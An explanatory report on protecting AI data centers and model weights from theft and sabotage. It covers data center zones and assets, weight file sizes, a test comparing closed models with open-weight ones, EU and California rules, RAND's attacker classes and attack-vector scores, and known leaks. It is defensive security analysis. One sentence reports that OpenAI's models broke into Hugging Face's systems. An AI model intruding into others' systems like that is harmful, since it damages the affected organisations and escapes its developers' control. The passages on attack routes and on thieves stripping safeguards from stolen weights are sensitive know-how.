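# Securing AI data centers against model theft and sabotage: closed frontier models and open-weight models

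## What an inference data center holds

An AI data center is one or more buildings filled with computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the work happens on accelerators, chips that perform many of a neural network's arithmetic operations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). During training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and the computers use them to handle requests such as answering a question in a chat window, processing a stack of invoices, or choosing a coding agent's next step. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

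Many developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. A closed frontier model is one whose weights are secret and whose capabilities are at or near the best currently available. Other developers publish their weights. The French company Mistral put the weights of its Large 4 on a public download site in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Anyone may download such an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. Closed and open-weight models can run in the same racks, and an operator has to protect the same things in either case, except for the weights.

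Security engineers usually divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, so stealing a copy of the weights file breaches it. Integrity means that nobody alters a system or its data without permission. An intruder who changes the weights so that the model gives subtly wrong answers violates integrity, even if no data leaves the building. Availability means that the service keeps running. A cooling failure that stops the machines affects only availability.

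### The path of a request

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data center into four zones. The access zone connects it to the outside world, the computing zone contains the accelerators, the storage zone holds data and models, and administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor everything.

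When a lawyer pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, the request reaches the access zone, which checks that the sender has an account. Software in this zone called an AI gateway receives the request, counts usage, enforces rate limits and may filter the content. Operators often log both the request and the answer for security and audit.

Next, the system picks a machine. *Lodestar* (2026) describes a gateway that splits the prompt into tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and compares them with an index of the text each group of accelerators has recently processed. A group that has already processed the same opening passage can skip it. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes Alibaba's system, in which a separate scheduler chooses machines by balancing saved work against each machine's current load. The front end then sends the tokens directly to the selected machines.

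*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that an inference data center's serving software copies the model's weights into the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory when the service starts. The weights stay there unencrypted for as long as the service runs. The accelerators read them at each step of generating an answer but do not change them.

*Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes two phases in producing the answer. During prefill, the accelerators process the whole contract in parallel. During decode, they produce the summary one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing the contract for every new token, they keep intermediate results in a store called the key-value cache. The finished summary goes back to the lawyer. Neither the lawyer nor anyone else outside the facility needs to receive any of the weights.

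*Simple is Better* (2026) notes that the cache remains in GPU or ordinary memory after the answer is complete, because a later request may reuse it. In Alibaba's design, the cache can also overflow into remote storage. The facility may therefore hold the contract in the gateway's logs and, in processed form, in several tiers of memory.

### What an attacker could want

For a closed frontier model, the weights are the most valuable thing to steal. RAND (2024), the American policy research organization, explained in a report on securing weights that they condense everything that went into training, including the data, the research and the spending on computing. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all of this and needs only two things to run the stolen model. One is computing power, which RAND priced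 at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

Theft of a closed model's weights creates safety risks as well as commercial losses. Many of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the modified model. The developer's other safeguards, such as monitoring users and closing accounts, do not apply to a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats a stolen closed model as posing much the same risks as an openly released one, potentially with none of the mitigations.

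An inference data center also holds users' data: prompts, outputs, cached state, logs, and any company documents or databases that the service consults while answering. Medical records or government files carry legal duties regardless of which model processes them.

Much of the serving software is public. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) names NVIDIA Dynamo, llm-d and SGLang Model Gateway among current routing systems, and all three are open-source projects. An operator needs to know that nobody has tampered with such code but has no reason to hide it. A leading developer also has unpublished methods for building and running its models, which it does need to keep secret. These algorithmic insights can be tiny. RAND observed that an engineer can leave a company with a model's architecture memorized, and that far more staff need to know the architecture than need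 to read the weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working toward the highest of RAND's five security levels, said that some secrets are a couple of lines of code. Defenses that rely on the large size of the weights therefore don't protect these insights.

Cryptographic keys are small too. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a system in which a model arrives encrypted and a key service releases the decryption key only after the hardware has proved what software it is running. Anyone who obtains both the key and the encrypted file has the model. Administrators' passwords and access tokens belong in the same class. Each server also has a small management processor that operates below the operating system and can restart the machine, change its startup settings and install low-level software. A stolen login for that processor may therefore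 be more useful to an attacker than one for the server.

Finally, the data center holds physical equipment, including accelerators and the systems that power and cool them. Accelerators are expensive, and damage to them may not be visible. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers electrically disturbed GPU memory by reading it in rapid patterns, badly degrading the accuracy of the models stored there. An attack on the control systems for power or cooling can take a whole site offline, even if the attacker has no access to the models.

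### How large the weights are

The size of a weights file follows from a short calculation:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of a model's learned numbers. Scientific computing often uses 32 or 64 bits for each number, but AI developers have moved to shorter formats to save memory and power. A parameter takes 2 bytes at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits, and half a byte at 4 bits, so a model with a trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes (TB), 1 TB, or 0.5 TB, respectively.

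Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so the most reliable figures come from open-weight models. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 TB. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) is the source for the download sizes of the two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April.

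| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Actual download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 0.8 TB | 0.865 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 0.57 TB | 0.14 TB | 0.16 TB |

The real files are 8 to 13 percent larger than the 4-bit estimate. Two things explain most of the excess for Kimi K3. Its format stores a one-byte scaling factor for every 32 numbers, which adds about 0.09 TB. An inventory in *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a converted copy of the model, also shows that only the "routed experts" use 4 bits. These are interchangeable sub-networks, and the model uses a handful of them for each token. The attention layers and the image-reading parts use more bits per number. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but which ones it uses changes from token to token, so a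 working copy needs the whole file.

In 2024 RAND estimated that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow substantially, which would make copying easier to notice or prevent. Parameter counts have grown, but storing each parameter in fewer bits has offset much of the increase in file size. Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary 2 TB portable drive.

### Secret weights and public weights

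RAND left open-weight models out of its analysis because once a developer has made a model public, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it." Someone who wants Kimi K3 can download it, and would gain nothing by breaking into one of the companies that serve it. The operator of an open-weight model therefore doesn't need to keep the weights confidential, or to pay for the most expensive defenses. For a closed frontier model, confidentiality is the hardest part of the operator's problem, because no one can recall a file that strangers have copied. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

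The other two goals, integrity and availability, still apply to open-weight models. RAND listed both as important but outside its scope. A company that serves Kimi K3 still has to make sure that the file it loads is the one Moonshot published, and Guo and Tomlinson point to a significant rise in malicious models on public download sites. The company also has to keep its customers' prompts private and its machines running.

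The exemption also covers only the published file. If a bank trains an open-weight model further on its own records, the resulting weights are not public and may contain traces of those records. A developer can also publish weights without giving up every claim to them. Willison notes that Kimi K3's license requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot enforces that requirement by contract, and a host's security does not affect it.

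### Why inference spreads weights further than training

A developer could in principle train a model in one guarded building, but serving it to millions of people is harder to confine. According to Jain and colleagues, weights in training change constantly and sit on a small number of tightly managed clusters, whereas for inference the developer makes many copies of a finished version and places them close to demand. These copies often run on accelerators that belong to a cloud company and share racks and networks with other customers' machines. The weights then stay unchanged in memory through millions of requests, so an intruder who captures one fragment can return later for the next.

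Their paper presents a defense for inference data centers, but the contrast with training is slightly overstated. Guo and Tomlinson describe training runs that now span several data centers over long-distance links, and Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. Inference does have one exposure that training can avoid. Customers expect an answer at any hour, so the machines that hold the weights need a permanent connection to the outside world. RAND listed this among its basic assumptions because it limits how far a commercial operator can isolate a model.

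Copies of a model can spread widely when its weights are openly available. When Willison wrote about the release of Kimi K3's weights, seven providers were already selling access to the model through one marketplace, OpenRouter.

### Owner, user and operator

Rented hardware adds a third party, the operator of the facility. Guo and Tomlinson use NVIDIA's term "Trust Dilemma" to describe the three-way problem among the model's owner, its users and the operator. For example, a hospital may want to run a closed model over patient records in a rented cluster. The developer fears that an administrator at the cluster will copy the weights. The hospital fears that the administrator will read the records, or that the developer will misuse them. The operator is running software it did not write and cannot be sure that the software will not attack the cluster or its other tenants. An operator would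 normally inspect the workload to address this risk, but the developer and the hospital both want to prevent that.

NVIDIA's proposed solution is the trusted execution environment, a region of the processor whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read. NVIDIA sells the chips that provide it. The technique protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that an operator can still refuse to start a workload or shut it down.

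The security problem is smaller when one party fills two roles. A developer that owns its data centers has to guard against its own staff and suppliers, but not an outside operator. When a model's weights are public, no one needs to keep them secret, but users still depend on the operator to keep their records private and to run the model it claims to run.

In the table, C stands for confidentiality, I for integrity and A for availability. A closed sub-frontier model is one that has secret weights but is clearly less capable than the best current models.

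| Asset | Closed frontier | Closed sub-frontier | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | C, I, A | C (mainly commercial), I, A | I, A |
| Prompts, outputs, cached state and logs | C, I, A | C, I, A | C, I, A |
| Serving software | I, A; C for unpublished parts | I, A; C for unpublished parts | I, A; C for unpublished parts |
| Algorithmic insights | C | C (mainly commercial) | C only for what the developer has not published |
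| Keys and administrators' credentials | C, I, A | C, I, A | C, I, A |
| Accelerators and servers | I, A | I, A | I, A |
| Power and cooling | I, A | I, A | I, A |

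## Deciding whether a model's weights need protection

Keeping weights secret is the most expensive job an inference data center can take on, so an operator should first ask whether a given model is worth protecting. A thief has little reason to take the large risk of stealing a model when one at least as good is free to download. But stealing a model six months ahead of anything public gives the thief six months' use of abilities that nobody else outside the developer can use unsupervised.

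### The test

The operator needs to know what a thief could do with these weights that the best downloadable model wouldn't allow, how much harm that would cause (or how much it would be worth), and how long the advantage would last. Multiplying gives a rough size for the loss:

loss from a theft = added harm or value per month × months until a public equal exists

A public equal is a downloadable model that matches the stolen one at whatever makes it dangerous or valuable. The months are counted from the theft to the date when such a model would have appeared without the theft, so posting the stolen weights online doesn't reduce the count. Paid access to the closed model isn't a public equal, because the developer monitors its use.

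Here is an example with mostly invented numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Suppose a closed model is so good at hacking that a stolen copy would add a 1 percent chance each month of a $1 billion incident, an expected loss of $10 million a month. Suppose also that open models match the closed model's hacking ability six months after its release, which is in line with recent estimates.

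- A theft on release day costs 6 × $10 million = $60 million.
- A theft five months after release costs $10 million, because only one month of advantage is left.
- A theft two months before release, while the developer is still testing the model in-house, costs $80 million.

If better security would cut the chance of a release-day theft from 10 percent to 2 percent, it is worth 0.08 × $60 million = $4.8 million, before counting any other benefits.

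This calculation is crude because it treats the thief's advantage as constant, when it shrinks as open models improve. If the advantage fell steadily to zero over the six months after release, the release-day theft would cost $30 million instead of $60 million, and the theft at five months would cost less than $1 million instead of $10 million. But some damage continues after an equally capable model is public. An intruder who used the stolen model to plant hidden access in a power company's network would still have that access, and a rival laboratory can use a stolen model to help build its own next one. The figures also leave out the developer's commercial losses. Most of the harm in the example falls on people other than the developer, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security, which is a good argument for having rules.

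Nobody has a reliable way to measure the 1 percent. The months are easier to estimate, and several groups have tried.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models hack with a set of 70 short tasks, in skills such as cryptography and attacking websites, and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break through on its own. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, four months behind the closed frontier on the short tasks and just under seven months behind on the range. For open models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI trusts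 the range result less than the short-task result because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long job.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and found it level with a closed model from February 2026 at hacking and with one from December 2025 overall. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, gives the newest hacking estimate, from October 2026, for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

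| Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed frontier | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | leading open models | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| General | average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
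| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | CAISI, in Digital Watch |

These figures show no clear trend. The gap AISI measured narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability went from about three months in October 2025 to four the following May. AISI also warned that its result couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure suggests that GLM-5.3 did not, because six or seven months before that model's August announcement is early 2026, before the jump. A developer who had planned in April on a four-month lag would have relaxed its protections in August, too early. An average lag is fine for budgeting, but a developer should protect a model until someone has tested a downloadable one and found it at least as good.

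### When one ability runs ahead

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objected to treating the gap as one number, because that hides which abilities the open models have caught up on. The open model Kimi K3 shows how much this can matter. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that, at its launch in July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in a general text ranking by the evaluator Arena. From that ranking alone, a company with a closed model of about the same rank might have decided that its weights were no longer worth stealing.

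*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from two government institutes, rated the model's hacking ability "significantly below" that of the most recent frontier models. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed. A closed model could therefore rank slightly below Kimi K3 overall but be far better at breaking into networks, so an attacker would gain a great deal by stealing it.

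The error can also go the other way. By CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 was about two months further ahead in hacking than in general ability, so a developer looking only at the general score would have thought that a public model matching its own at hacking was further off than it was. In the model card for the successor, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training that a developer does after the main run. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and the new model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks of exploitation, the use of a flaw to break in.

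The operator therefore has to do the calculation separately for each ability that matters, such as hacking, biology or AI research, and should protect the weights if any result is large. Evidence on hacking is now fairly good, but AISI cautions against generalizing from it to other abilities, so a developer who wants to know the lag in biology has to run its own comparison.

### Five kinds of model

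A closed frontier model needs protection on any reasonable inputs, because the advantage per month is at its largest and nearly all the months remain. Each new model begins a new period of advantage, so a data center that always serves its developer's newest model will always have weights that need protection, even though older files eventually stop mattering much. The next decision is how strong the protection should be, which depends on who is likely to attack.

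Whether a closed sub-frontier model's weights need protection depends on which open-weight models have been released since. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and in AISI's tests the open-weight GLM-5.2 had roughly matched it at hacking by June 2026. A criminal who wanted that level of hacking would then have done better to download GLM-5.2 than to steal Opus 4.5. AISI estimated that one long range run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5, and safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open models. If Anthropic found that open models also roughly matched Opus 4.5 at every other dangerous ability, it could treat the old weights as an ordinary trade secret. They would still have commercial value, since a competitor could sell access to them or study how Anthropic built the model.

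An open-weight model scores zero on this test, but it can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks, for about $1,000 each. It did so for six releases. Guarding a server room can't prevent these attacks, because the attacker already has a copy of the model.

Someone who steals a private fine-tune of an open model gains only what the extra training added. For a bank's customer-service model, that is mostly know-how and customer data, which call for ordinary commercial and privacy protection. Extra training can also add more dangerous capabilities. GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, but has more than double GLM-5.2's scores at exploiting flaws. If Z.ai had not released the GLM-5.3 weights, they would have been a private retraining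 of an openly available model. A security company that trains an open model to break into its clients' systems, with their permission, could end up with a similar model, and should test it against the best public models before deciding how to store it.

The last case is a model whose developer plans to publish the weights but hasn't done so yet. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks of advantage looks trivial. The release date is only a plan, though, and the tests may change it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they turn up something bad enough to cancel the release, and that an open equal from elsewhere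 would then take six months. The expected wait is

0.9 × 0.5 months + 0.1 × 6 months = 1.05 months

or about double the planned delay. A theft would also make the testing pointless, because the developer could no longer act on a bad result. In this case Z.ai did go ahead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, after which the company published the weights. Until that day it had good reason to guard them as if they would stay secret.

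### Where existing rules draw the line

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI comes closest to this test. In Commitment 6, developers who sign it agree to protect models that carry "systemic risk" (the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models) against theft and unauthorized release. The commitment exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. Otherwise the duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it still covers a model awaiting open release.

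This is stricter than the test in two ways. First, a model that only ties with a public one isn't inferior to it, so its developer gets no exemption. Second, the model must be inferior to a single public model. A thief can download Kimi K3 for coding and GLM-5.3 for hacking, but a developer can't combine their strengths to claim the exemption. The commitment's wording is less clear about a closed model that is weaker than a public one overall but stronger at hacking. Since the stated purpose is to keep systemic risks from theft acceptable, the sensible reading is that such a model is not exempt.

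California took a different route in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer. The word "unreleased" excludes open-weight models once their files are public, but closed models that people use online are still covered because their weights haven't been released. The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't exempt models that an open-weight model has surpassed.

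SB 53 does make an allowance for public information in its definition of catastrophic risk. A model's output doesn't count if the same information is publicly available in a similar form, but according to an analysis by the California Assembly, it must come from "a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are a broad class that includes the models behind chatbots, so a developer can point to a textbook but not to Kimi K3. In the findings at the start of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers also noted that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Their concern was how dangerous a model is in itself, while the European exemption depends on how it compares with models already released.

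*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lets each developer decide which models need protection. The draft standard, written for the highest of RAND's security levels, protects "covered models", which are frontier models that pass capability thresholds the developer has designated. It is meant mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating AI research completely. Such a laboratory's model rates high on both factors of the test, because it is worth a great deal per month to a rival, and an equally capable public model may take longer to arrive if the owner uses its model to build better ones faster. However, a developer that dislikes the cost of protection can set the thresholds so high that no model ever meets them.

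The leading companies have published their own thresholds. Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and version 3.3 took effect in May 2026. A model crosses the policy's threshold for accelerating AI research if it doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would take one. Another threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the AI research threshold then in force, but it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like.

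The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to deploy it. The Critical requirement fits the earlier example, in which the most damaging theft happened before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

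These company thresholds mostly don't change when open models improve. In OpenAI's governance framework, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for chemical and biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A closed model therefore stays in that tier even if downloadable models can give the same help.

Developers have good reason to use a fixed baseline when deciding what to release. If each compared its model only with the latest public one, each could release something slightly more dangerous than the last, and nobody would be responsible for the total increase in danger. A moving baseline makes more sense for deciding whether to protect a model's weights, because stealing them adds very little harm once an equally capable model is free to download. A developer could reasonably use fixed thresholds for releases and a comparison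 with public models to decide when to stop paying for the strongest protection.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

How soon an open-weight model matches a closed one depends partly on policy, which the AI industry debated publicly in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to matching the best US models, and reports suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, companies including Microsoft, Meta and Mistral signed a letter to policymakers, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI also joined, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

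The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of them on release, but argued against prohibiting them. They reasoned that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix flaws first, and open models make such ability widely available. They added that closed models don't guarantee safety, because intruders can breach them, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

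Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with much of the letter, but disputed the claim that wide access necessarily favors defenders. His main counterexample was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defense would take years to develop and distribute. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, so that evidence would decide the question before release.

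Both sides had some evidence on hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounted how the public download site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in 2026. A critic in the same article thought the general lesson was overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. AISI takes a position in between, treating the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix flaws before everyone has the same abilities.

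The letter's argument about defenders applies to publication but not to theft. When Z.ai publishes a model, a hospital's security team can download it the same day as the gang that wants to attack the hospital, but when someone quietly steals a closed model, only the thief gets an unrestricted copy. Someone who fully agrees with the letter therefore still has reason to protect unreleased weights, and more reason if closed models really are single points of failure.

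The two camps' proposals differ in how long they would require protection to last. The frequent, capable open releases that the signatories want would shorten the time until a public model matches a closed one. Amodei's proposals would tend to lengthen it. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), which Amodei thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US frontier. Mandatory testing could also delay or prevent some open releases. These measures may be good policy, but they would also make a stolen copy of a closed model useful for longer, raising both the incentive to steal one and the amount worth spending to prevent it.

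## Who tries to steal models, and by what routes

A ransomware gang, a rival company, an employee with a grudge or an intelligence service might want to steal a closed frontier model. Their resources differ so much that a defense that stops a ransomware gang may barely slow an intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights therefore sorted attacks by the attackers' resources, and later standards build on its scale.

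### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5) and defines each by the largest operation it includes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND study on protecting unpublished methods, uses the same definitions.

| Class | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
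| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from varied professions | a year | up to $10 million |
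| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion |

RAND's OC3 category includes both criminal syndicates, which have money and tools but start outside the company, and insiders such as senior researchers, who have little money but already have access. RAND grouped them because defending against one costs about as much as defending against the other, although the defenses only partly overlap.

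The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency can run operations in several of them. RAND judged that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most. The developer of a closed frontier model should therefore expect OC4 attempts, and has to judge whether its model is valuable enough to be one of some government's top priorities. A state can also do more than the budgets imply, because it has usually already paid for its hacking tools, wiretaps and front companies, so one more operation costs it far less than it would cost an attacker starting from nothing.

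Attackers in the lower classes threaten every data center, including one that serves only open-weight models, because their crimes can make money even when there are no secret weights to steal. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses OC1 to OC3 to model ordinary cybercrime. Its OC1 attacker commits email fraud, one of its OC2 attackers steals data with purchased passwords, and its OC3 syndicates use ransomware or flood a service with traffic until it fails.

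### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts to find out what each class can do. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers collected possible ways of reaching the weights, which they called attack vectors, from these experts and from published work. They kept a vector if they could find a real attack that had used it, if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. The final list has 38 vectors in nine groups, ranging from unpatched software and exposed passwords to bribery, tampering with suppliers and a military takeover of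 the building.

The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each vector. RAND showed them the combined estimates, asked for corrections and finally brought experts together in workshops to argue about the scores. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. These are some of the results:

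| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large supply of flaws unknown to the software's makers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
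| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A criminal syndicate is about as good as a state at fooling or bribing employees. It does worse at attacks that need years of preparation or legal cover, such as wiretaps and planted job candidates. Nine of RAND's 38 attack vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3, the criminal syndicate class, and higher for at least one of the two state classes (RAND's text gives the number as eight).

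Counting the scores of 4 or 5 in the table gives a rough idea of how many good options each attacker has. An amateur has none, a lone professional has 2, an OC3 attacker (a gang or insider) has 13, a standard state operation has 18 and a top-priority one (OC5) has 29. The increase from OC3 to a standard state operation is therefore smaller than the increases just before and after it. A company that has secured itself against its own staff and against syndicates has already dealt with many of the routes a state would try first. Most of the exotic routes become good options only at OC5, and they are also the most expensive to close.

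A score isn't the chance of stealing the model. RAND counted a vector as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, and a full theft usually strings several together. Suppose a theft takes three steps, each with a 70 percent chance, and that the steps are independent. The whole operation then succeeds with probability

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

But a state can try again. With three independent attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is

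1 − (1 − 0.34)³ = 0.71

In reality, the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a failed one may alert the defender. The scores also assume the victim has only the basic security of an average technology company, and a leading AI developer should have better security.

The numbers are also rough for other reasons. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, so the scores a developer would use to justify its most expensive defenses are the least certain. RAND suspected that it was underestimating the threat, because capable states probably have methods that no outsider has seen.

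### What thieves have taken so far

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The cases that have come to light since then involve documents, conversations and models' outputs. Thefts of weights could still have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place, or been kept from the public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never learns about the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they know of.

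RAND counted two leaks of model weights, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and about a week after the announcement someone posted the files for anyone to download. In Mistral's case, the chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had posted a compressed copy of an older model. In both cases the developer had already given the file to outsiders, so nobody had to break into a data center. Both companies also released many of their later models openly, so the leaks probably did less harm than the loss of a closed frontier model would today.

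The next most serious losses are technical secrets. *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, The New York Times, 2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If that was right, the attack would rate OC3 at most on RAND's scale.

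Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Much of it concerned the supercomputers on which Google trains and runs its models. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large models, and prosecutors cited documents about replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform there (Business Today, 2026).

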